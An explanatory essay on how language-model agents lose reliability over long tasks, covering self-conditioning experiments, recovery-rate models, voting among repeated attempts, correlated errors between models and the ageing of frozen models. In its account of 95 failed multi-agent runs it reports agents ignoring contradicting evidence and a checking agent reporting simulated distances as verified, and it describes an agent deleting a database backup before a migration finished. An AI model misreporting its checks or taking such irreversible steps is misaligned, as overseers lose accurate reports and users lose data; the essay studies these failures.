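*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so only the execution could go wrong. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models answered without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

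The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, right or wrong, so the fall was not just an old mistake being counted again. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a perfect history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as they planted more errors. They named this second effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it arises because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more.

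Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors. So greater size largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier errors no longer lowered their accuracy. At turn 100, it was about the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even if all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. For models that answered without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but asking them to check their own answers helped only in part. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude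 4 Sonnet did 432, while the largest models answering directly did no more than six.

Many agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this narrow form may no longer limit them much. But errors in the running-total task are unusually easy to recover from, because the model can ignore what it wrote earlier and work out the right answer from information still in view. When an agent renames an account or sends a payment, it changes the situation it faces next, so it has to take its earlier actions into account.

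Evidence from practical work is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a coding agent based on GPT-4, in which 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. A failed edit may make the next one harder, but it is also a sign that the file was already difficult to edit. In repeated runs of another benchmark, when one tool call departed from the usual sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. That comparison held the model and the task fixed, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

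An error can also do lasting damage without causing new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on keeping a ledger for 400 steps with thinking switched off. The model numbered each record, copied its code, added two figures and flagged any code that had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 20 undisturbed runs, a total of 8,000 steps. The count went wrong in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, and also when the added text listed the codes already seen, which was meant to help.

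Serval then planted a count that was ten too high. The count stayed ten too high in all 20 runs, as expected if the model simply adds one to its last number. Similarly, in the chain of yes-or-no answers, one mistake makes the later answers wrong even if the model makes no others. When the correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and the experiment did not test whether a single reminder would be enough.

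### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

In the simple formula p^N, every error is final. Wang and colleagues add the possibility of recovery with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error and becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. The *recovery rate* r is the chance per step that the agent notices and undoes an existing error.

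In this illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step (q), and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly at each step (b). Without recovery, about 11% of runs have avoided irreversible failure after 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 64% have. Some of these surviving runs still contain an error. Only about 5% of all runs are clean at that point without recovery, compared with 58% with it.

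After many steps, a constant fraction δ of the surviving runs fails at each step, where δ is the smaller solution of δ² − (q + r + b)δ + qb = 0. Without recovery, δ is 3%, and half of the surviving runs fail every 23 steps. With r at 25%, δ is 0.46%, and this half-life rises to 150 steps. The table adds three variations on that case.

| Chance of an error (q) | Recovery rate (r) | Chance of irreversible failure (b) | Surviving at 100 steps | Half-life in steps |
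|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 5% | 11% | 23 |
| 3% | 25% | 5% | 64% | 150 |
| 3% | 50% | 5% | 77% | 266 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 5% | 79% | 289 |
| 3% | 25% | 0.5% | 95% | 1,314 |

Doubling the recovery rate helps almost as much as halving the error rate. Either may be the easier improvement, particularly for a model that already makes few errors.

If no error is irreversible, so that b is zero, reliability settles at a steady level. Let c be the share of runs that are clean. At each step, a share qc of all runs goes from clean to contaminated and a share r(1 − c) goes back. The two flows balance when c = r/(q + r), which is 89% with these numbers. If all runs start clean, c comes within half a percentage point of that level in ten steps and stays there. Halving q raises the steady level exactly as much as doubling r, because the level depends only on the ratio of the two.

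If b is above zero, there is no steady level. Better recovery can delay the decline in surviving runs but can't stop it. Even with a 25% recovery rate, only about 1% of runs survive 1,000 steps, and that share keeps falling towards zero.

For the clean share to hold steady, every kind of error must also have some chance of being undone. If one error in ten is of a kind the agent never notices, these errors accumulate and the clean share falls towards zero, even if all of them could be reversed. The miscounting in Serval's experiment went unnoticed in this way until the reminder arrived. An average recovery rate would hide the problem because it combines errors the agent fixes quickly with errors it never fixes.

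The invoice agent starts afresh with each invoice, so it has to complete only 20 steps at a time, not 1,000. If it corrects half of its errors before they matter, the effective error rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1% per step, and the share of invoices with an uncorrected error falls from 3.9% to about 2% (1 − 0.999^20). This would account for the 20 wrong payments on the first day.

If errors are spread evenly over the 18 steps before the payment goes out, a recovery rate of only about 9% per step is enough to undo half of them in time. Early errors are more likely to be undone because more steps remain. At that rate, an error with 16 steps to go has a 78% chance of being undone before the payment, compared with 17% for an error with two steps to go.

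### Ninety-five failed runs

The main study by Wang and colleagues, a preprint from Villanova University, is about how agents behave after an error. It covers 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. A language model, Claude, read each run in full and followed a written protocol to record where the error began, what contradicted it, and how the agents responded. No humans annotated the same runs with this protocol, so there is no direct measure of the accuracy of Claude's annotations.

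In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, the error that led to the failure usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one of these, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

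Human annotators had previously marked a decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, which provides a partial check on Claude's starting points. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of runs. Counting even one-step differences, it was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected because the humans looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run, while Claude looked for the earliest error that led to the failure.

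Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, yet no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false assumption behind the old one, and soon got stuck again. The study included only failed runs, and a run in which the agents fully corrected the error would probably have succeeded, so the lack of full recoveries doesn't show that the recovery rate is zero. The same selection inflates the share of runs in which agents ignored the evidence. To estimate r, researchers would have to study successful runs as well.

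Some failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in the larger collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This count came from a text search of the logs and does not depend on Claude's judgement.

### When self-correction works

To correct itself, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, find the error and fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured detection and correction separately in three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong solutions but corrected only 27% when asked to check them. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% but corrected 29%, perhaps because it solved the problems again and happened to reach a different answer.

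Li concludes that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper. That conclusion rests on DeepSeek-Chat, which made only 30 errors and corrected five. The 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Li also claims that telling the models where they had located their errors made all three worse, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from five to eight.

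A larger problem is that Li tested correction only on wrong answers. In practice nobody knows beforehand which answers are wrong, so the model has to recheck all of them and may spoil some that were right. Suppose 39 of the day's 1,000 invoices contain an error and a final check fixes half of them, or 19 to 20. If the check also wrongly alters 2% of the other 961, it spoils about 19, so the number of wrong invoices barely changes.

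A check is more useful when it brings in new information. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that models may fail to improve, and can get worse, when they recheck their own reasoning without outside feedback, but that feedback or independent questions help. When one researcher planted faults in agents' tools, the agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Another benchmark placed agents in 2,250 desktop situations where something had already gone wrong, and they recognised the problem at most 44% of the time.

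The German invoice misread as 1.25 euros is an example of a plausible wrong value. If the agent reread its notes, it would only see 1.25 again, but checking the purchase order could expose the error because that document doesn't depend on how the agent read the invoice. The annotation of the 95 failed runs suggests that an independent judge with access to the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of them, and that rechecking the agent's beliefs against the actual state of files and websites could have caught it in 43%. Both figures are judgements, because nobody reran the agents with these checks.

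### Actions that cannot be undone

Computer systems often recover by returning to a saved state. According to the same annotation, this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have gone wrong again from the same point. These runs involved almost no actions with effects on outside systems. Returning to a saved state after a payment can do harm, because the invoice agent loses its record of sending the money.

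An AI system that returns to a state saved before it made a payment may pay a second time. It can also pay twice without returning to a saved state, if the bank makes the payment but the confirmation gets lost. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, leading models repeated a request that was still in progress, or that had reached them twice, in 56% to 74% of cases. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Adding keys to every request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

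Keys are less dependable with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent writes each request from scratch. If the software derives the key from the wording and the wording changes, the receiving system treats the second request as new. A key made from the supplier's name and the invoice number would avoid this, if the agent reads both correctly.

A company can also delay irreversible actions until the checks are complete. If payments wait in a queue while the agent runs ten more checking steps, a recovery rate of 9% per step would correct about 80% of errors in time, instead of half, leaving roughly eight wrong payments a day. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as the ones already corrected.

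The order of the steps in a plan affects how much recovery is possible. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data. When the move failed, there was nothing left to restore. Based on more than 3,100 runs, they argue that early planning mistakes often turn recoverable errors into irreversible ones. They classified the failures but did not rerun the agents with corrected early plans, so we don't know how many of the runs better plans would have saved.

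## Voting among repeated attempts

An agent that doesn't notice its mistakes may still avoid their consequences if it attempts each step several times and the right answers outvote the wrong ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a preprint by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes MAKER, a system that used a small, cheap language model to make more than a million moves in a row without an error. This result is the strongest case that compounding errors need not cap reliability.

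The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed with more.

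### How MAKER works

MAKER makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next step. No call includes the long history of earlier answers that lowered accuracy in the running-total experiment.

For each move, the software samples answers from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The record run used GPT-4.1-mini with k set to 3.

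The software also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, and asks again. In the preprint's tests, about one in 1,000 short responses was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The filter helped mainly by reducing the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong.

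### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, where p is above one half, and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the vote. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has n wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability (1 − p)^(n+k) × p^n. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is, so the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

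If each vote is right with probability p = 0.9 and an answer needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, the odds that the right answer wins are 9³, or 729, to 1, which is a probability of 99.86%. Each further vote of lead multiplies the odds by nine. A task with a thousand times as many steps needs an error rate per step about a thousand times lower, which takes only about three more votes of lead. For a 90% chance of finishing, k must be 5 for a thousand steps, 8 for a million and 11 for a billion. In general, for s steps and a target success rate of t, k must be about ln(s/ln(1/t))/ln(p/(1 − p)), so it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

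With an error rate of 0.1% per attempt, the formula gives MAKER a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle at k = 3, but only about 35% at k = 2. *Raven*, a company report from EverMind AI (2026), proves that a task split into steps succeeds with probability at least one minus the sum of the steps' hazards. This holds even if errors at different steps are related, provided each output suits the step that receives it.

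A vote takes about k/(2p − 1) valid responses on average. At p = 0.9 and k = 8, that is ten calls per step, or ten million for a million steps. The total cost of a task with s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps. MAKER's run needed at least three calls per move, and these first three rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost. Assigning more steps to each call would be far more expensive, because long answers rarely match exactly. If each call had to produce 100 steps at p = 0.9, a million-step task would cost about 25,000 times as much.

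If the invoice agent met all the conditions, a lead of two votes would be enough. At an error rate of 0.2% per step, it would reduce the number of invoices containing an error from 39 a day to about one every 12 days, and would take roughly twice as many calls.

### Conditions that the puzzle meets

Each move in the Towers of Hanoi has exactly one right answer, and a short description of the position is enough to find it. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy, so they tested whether it could carry out a plan, not make one. In a smaller experiment, the models had to split up multiplication problems themselves. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

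Voting suits only some office work. Several attempts at reading an invoice amount are easy to compare, but two drafts of an e-mail to a supplier will almost never match word for word. Another model could judge whether the drafts mean the same thing, but it would make its own errors. The agent also has to finish voting before it sends a payment.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong answer at every step. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time at 99 steps of a 100-step task, but gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at the remaining step. Voting will usually select the wrong answer at that step.

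| Required lead (k) | All 99 ordinary steps right | Exceptional step right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.003% | 40% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 87% | 23% | 20% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Requiring a small lead in votes helps because it removes the errors at the ordinary steps. Requiring a larger lead makes the whole task less likely to succeed, because it makes a probable error at the exceptional step nearly certain. If 1% of the steps in a million-step task were like the exceptional one, 10,000 steps would go wrong under strict voting. For questions with two possible answers, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

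MAKER needed 18 votes to settle one very difficult move, the 10,241st. The published samples show two competing wrong answers, both of which read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end. They proposed the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate answers, which split the wrong votes. Further samples confirmed that the right answer was still the most likely one. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues had tried 10,000 random moves twice and found none that was wrong both times. But those were only about 1% of the moves, so the test had about a 99% chance of missing a single bad one.

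The remaining condition is that errors be independent. Separate attempts by one model at a given step are independent random draws, but across many steps their errors are correlated because the model finds some steps harder than others. If the correlation between votes is γ, *Odds Law* finds that n votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of models that judge other models' answers, assuming every pair of judges is equally correlated.

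Correlation of this kind means that voting needs more attempts, but it can still work. If the right answer is more likely than not at every step, the majority answer will be right given enough attempts. Repeating the same model can't correct steps where it favours a wrong answer. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task mostly all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that such steps are common. Adding different models to the vote might correct some of these errors, depending on how often the models make the same mistakes.

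### Programs written independently

In lectures in 1952, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running copies side by side and taking majorities, provided that the parts fail independently and not too often. *N-version programming* applies this idea to software: several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

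In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-launch decision program, without contact with one another, and ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

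The preprint *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of one million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs shared the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle enclosing them.

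Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful, because groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. One very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, since two programs with the same mistake outvote a third that is right.

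Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve mostly older models on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain they calculated would occur if the programs failed independently. For programs from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the preprint's other counts, which imply that about 68% of the programs eligible for voting passed every test. The figure may cover only the ordinary tests.

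### How often different models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to agree when wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become harder to correct by voting.

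Some of this agreement arises because every model tends to pick certain wrong options. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. They measured how different two models were by how little one's text helped compress the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared error averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar, which is still above chance.

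Combining many models can be worse than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When several models were wrong, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. The vote also gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, which would lower its score even if the models' errors overlapped less.

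*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much error would remain with an unlimited number of voters. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the correlations measured between families of open-weight models would leave 21% to 90% of a single voter's error, so the error rate would fall from 20% to between about 4% and 18%. Correlated errors also limit panels of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

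A high correlation between models' forecasting errors is not always evidence that they make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A forecasting error is the gap between a stated probability and what happened, and all three models face the same outcomes. Even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors, because a surprising event makes them all wrong at once.

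### The invoice errors that voting leaves

Suppose half of the invoice agent's errors are random slips, and the rest come from steps it gets wrong every time, such as reading "1.250" as 1.25. Accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes removes nearly all the slips. About 20 invoices a day would still contain an error, down from 39, and extra votes would not reduce that number. If the agent and the clerk still catch half of the errors in time, wrong payments fall from 20 a day to ten. They may catch fewer, since every attempt agrees on the errors that remain.

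Giving each attempt the information in a different form can help with some of these. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers used the same model with different forms of input, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them. The invoice agent could read the amount once from the page image and once from the text file. If it misreads the full stop in both, it still needs the purchase order to find the error. The agent can also pass the invoice to a person when the vote is split, but a mistake repeated in every attempt doesn't split the vote.

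## How an unchanged model loses accuracy as the world changes

Repeated attempts can't correct an error caused by outdated knowledge, because every attempt relies on the same knowledge. Suppose the company never updates its invoice agent's model or document-reading software, while suppliers redesign their invoices and the government changes its tax rules. How much accuracy the agent loses depends on how far the new cases differ from the old ones and whether those differences affect its answers.

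### A limit on the error after a change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard upper limit for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an invoice is fit to pay. Let S be the population of old cases, T the population of new ones, and H a class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design. For every model in the class,

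error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

If researchers estimate d from samples, they also have to add an allowance for sampling error.

The error on S is the share of old cases the model gets wrong, which testers can measure before release.

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the new cases differ from the old ones, based on how often models in the class disagree with each other. Half of d is the largest gap, across all pairs of models, between how often a pair disagrees on old cases and how often it disagrees on new ones. If one pair disagrees on 3% of old invoices and 11% of new ones, and no other pair has a larger gap, ½d is 8 percentage points. Estimating d requires samples of old and new invoices but not their correct answers.

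The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on old and new cases that any single model in the class can achieve. Suppose a tax change reverses the right answer for 10% of invoices but leaves their text the same. Any single model must get each of these invoices wrong either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10%.

The proof compares the model with the best joint model. On old cases, the two disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates. On new cases, they disagree at most ½d more often than on old ones. The model can be wrong about a new case only if it disagrees with the best joint model or both are wrong, so its error rate on new cases is at most the rate of disagreement plus the best joint model's error rate. With an error of 2% on old cases, a ½d of 8 points and a λ of 1%, the model gets at most 11% of new cases wrong.

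### Why the limit makes a poor forecast

The distance covers every difference that models in the class could detect, including differences that don't affect the answer. For example, because invoices carry dates, a flexible class contains two models that agree on every invoice dated this year and disagree on every invoice dated next year. That makes ½d 100 percentage points, so the limit allows for an error on every new invoice even if only the dates have changed. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that limits of this kind are useless whenever the class can perfectly separate old data from new. Hiding the dates from the models may reduce the distance, but then no model can apply the old tax rule before the change and the new rule after it, so λ rises.

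Nobody can measure λ without correct answers for the new cases, and a company that had those could measure the new error directly. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 limits of this kind and found that none had been calculated in full in its original paper. They then tested four on images of handwritten digits and on X-rays, under favourable conditions in which the correct answer for each image stayed the same and every kind of new image also occurred among the old ones. All four limits came out above 100%. Some became informative when the researchers measured how far training had moved the network from a partly trained version instead of from an arbitrary starting point.

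Rosenfeld and Garg propose a tighter upper limit on a model's error on new cases. They train a second model to give the same answers as the first on old cases and different answers as often as possible on new ones. If the two models differ on 1% of old cases and 6% of new ones, they add the 5-point difference to the first model's error on old cases, plus an allowance for sampling error. The limit is valid only if the first model's error has risen by no more than that difference. This assumption held in nearly all of their tests on images, but they stress that no limit is possible without some assumption about the change.

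Their method also depends on finding a good critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the usual training objectives can favour a critic that does not have the largest difference. With a corrected objective, they found a larger difference in almost 80% of their tests, which suggests that the earlier method often sets the limit too low. Both analyses assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, so they do not cover the tax change.

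### Ageing curves

Another way to estimate the decline is to train models on old data and test them on later data. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments for each of 128 pairings of model and dataset, and found a loss of quality in 91% of the pairings. For each simulation, they picked a random release date and a random age, trained a model on the year of data before the release date, and tested it on data from that long after the release.

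The result of each simulation is the ratio of the model's mean squared error at the chosen age to its error at release. A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Plotting the ratios against age gives an *ageing curve*, with a median and lines for the better and worse quarters of the results. Because the release dates vary, a single bad month has little effect on the curve.

Some models declined gradually, and others failed suddenly. One neural network worked well for a year before its error rose steeply, while a ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients) stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the median error stayed fairly low but the errors became more spread out, so a user who watched only the median would have missed the worst failures. The length of the training period also mattered. A network trained on three months of weather data had errors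 that rose and fell with the seasons, with higher peaks than the same network trained on a full year.

The 91% figure is hard to interpret because Vela and colleagues do not say how large an increase in error they counted as degradation. Their measure also depends on the size of the numbers a model predicts. If a share price doubles and a model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples, so the model appears to have aged. Since 11 of the 32 datasets were share prices, rising prices may account for some of the reported decline.

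### Whether a model can age without drift

Vela and colleagues regard ageing as separate from data drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. They point out that models trained on the same data aged very differently, and that they chose datasets without abrupt changes. They also argue that random release dates reduced the influence of drift, and conclude that the causes of ageing need correcting in the models, not in the data.

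A frozen model always gives the same prediction for the same input, so its expected error stays the same if later cases come from the same distribution of inputs and right answers as the test cases at release. A lasting rise in error therefore requires some change in the data, even if nobody has spotted it. Vela and colleagues looked for abrupt changes only in the quantity the models had to predict, so they could have missed a sudden change in the inputs or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Choosing release dates at random does not remove drift either. If waiting times fall steadily, later cases will have shorter waits than those in the model's training data, whatever its release date.

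The same drift can harm one model and leave another unaffected. Suppose the number of patients grows by the same amount each year, and two models predict it from the date. A linear model can continue the trend. A random forest, which averages outcomes from its training data, can never predict more than the highest number in that data, so its error grows every year. The amount of drift is the same for both models, so it isn't enough to predict how much accuracy each will lose. A company that monitors only its incoming data may therefore retrain a model that is still accurate, or keep one that has begun to fail.

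### Hospital models over two to nine years

Hospitals keep records for many years, so researchers can study how models perform there over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland. Models predicting deaths in hospital remained useful for over a year and then slowly declined. In another study it reviews, seven models for predicting acute kidney injury ranked patients by risk about as well after nine years as at the start, but their probability estimates had become inaccurate.

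A change in how common a disease is can have this effect. Suppose its frequency doubles from 10% to 20% while patients with and without it look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of having the disease are multiplied by (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25. If the old model gives a patient a 15% risk, the true risk is now about 28%. Whether this error matters depends on how a clinic uses the scores. The order of the patients stays the same, so a clinic that examines the 50 at highest risk would choose the same people, but a clinic that treats everyone above 20% would miss this patient. In the kidney study, Guan and colleagues attribute the inaccurate probabilities partly to such changes in frequency and partly to changes in how symptoms relate to outcomes.

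Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, a preprint, propose a measure called the *ageing effect*. They studied models that predict suicide attempts from the health records of psychiatric patients at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston. Their starting point is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who later attempted suicide than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. To find the ageing effect after a given number of years, they test an old model and a new one on the same year's patients and calculate

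(new AUC − old AUC) / (new AUC − 0.5),

then average the result over the available test years. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the older model has lost 10% of the new model's advantage over guessing.

| Training method | Average AUC when new | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| All past years pooled | 0.800 | 5.14% | 12.1% |
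| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.46% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.47% | 5.16% |

ADAPT is the researchers' own method. It fits a model to each past year and considers mixtures of these models that still work on recent patients. It then chooses a model that performs well even if the least favourable mixture turns out to describe the future. Maximin also guards against the worst case, but without checking which cases are still plausible. Maximin's AUC fell the least over eight years because it was lower to begin with. An eight-year-old ADAPT model would have an AUC of roughly 0.79, still well above a new Maximin model's.

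The ageing effect measures how far an old model has fallen behind a new one, not how far its own score has dropped. For example, a model trained on pooled data up to 2015 scored 0.824 on patients from 2020, while a model trained on data up to 2019 scored 0.888. The older model's score was still above 0.800, the pooled method's average on patients from the year of training. The 2020 patients were probably easier to rank, so an old model's score could rise even as it fell further behind a new one. The older model had also learned from fewer years of data, so not all of the gap is due to age.

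The eight-year losses are based on only three pairs of years, because the models date from 2010 to 2020. All three pairs span the change in diagnostic coding around 2016, which may account for much of the loss, so dividing 12.1% by eight would not give a reliable yearly rate.

### Forecasts that mostly held up

Some frozen models in practical use do not noticeably lose accuracy. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied models that forecast how much processing power and memory the Dutch bank ING will need over the next two weeks. They used about nine months of data from eight machines, with one series for processor use and one for memory use on each. They trained one version of each model on the first weeks of data and then left it unchanged.

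In most of the 16 series, the unchanged model's error stayed roughly level. Memory forecasts gradually got worse for five of the eight machines. On another machine, the error in the processor forecasts jumped in the first weeks and then fell sharply without retraining. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues infer that processor use had returned to its earlier pattern. The test was too short to show yearly cycles or whether the stable forecasts would have stayed stable for another year.

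These results suggest that a model stays accurate longer if its training data include the kinds of change that will occur later. The network trained on a full year of weather had data from every season, and the processor forecasts recovered when an old pattern returned. ADAPT also uses patterns from many earlier years. The influence of the main risk factors varied about half as much from one year's ADAPT model to the next as it did between single-year models. However, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as another pandemic, would need other measures.

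### Language models and outdated facts

A language model can become outdated even if the questions stay the same, because it learns facts from text that ends at a certain date and some of those facts later change. Guan and colleagues call this *knowledge staleness*. In medicine, a stale model may apply old diagnostic criteria or fail to recognise a disease that appeared after its training, as COVID-19 did for earlier models. A model may detect that a new disease is unfamiliar, but a changed guideline is harder to detect because the old one still provides a plausible answer.

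The rate of loss depends heavily on what people ask. Suppose each company replaces its chief executive every five years on average and is equally likely to do so at any time. A model that could name every chief executive correctly at the end of its training data would give the wrong name for 18% of companies a year later (1 − e^(−1/5)) and 33% after two years. Its answers about where a given executive was born would not go out of date. If questions are split evenly between the two kinds, the overall error is about 9% after one year and 16% after two, and it never exceeds 50%. The loss slows because fewer and fewer of the remaining correct answers are ones that can go out of date.

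An unchanged model starts losing accuracy when its training data end, not when it is released. If it is released nine months later, about 14% of its answers about chief executives are wrong on the first day. A test that uses an answer key from the training period would mark those answers correct.

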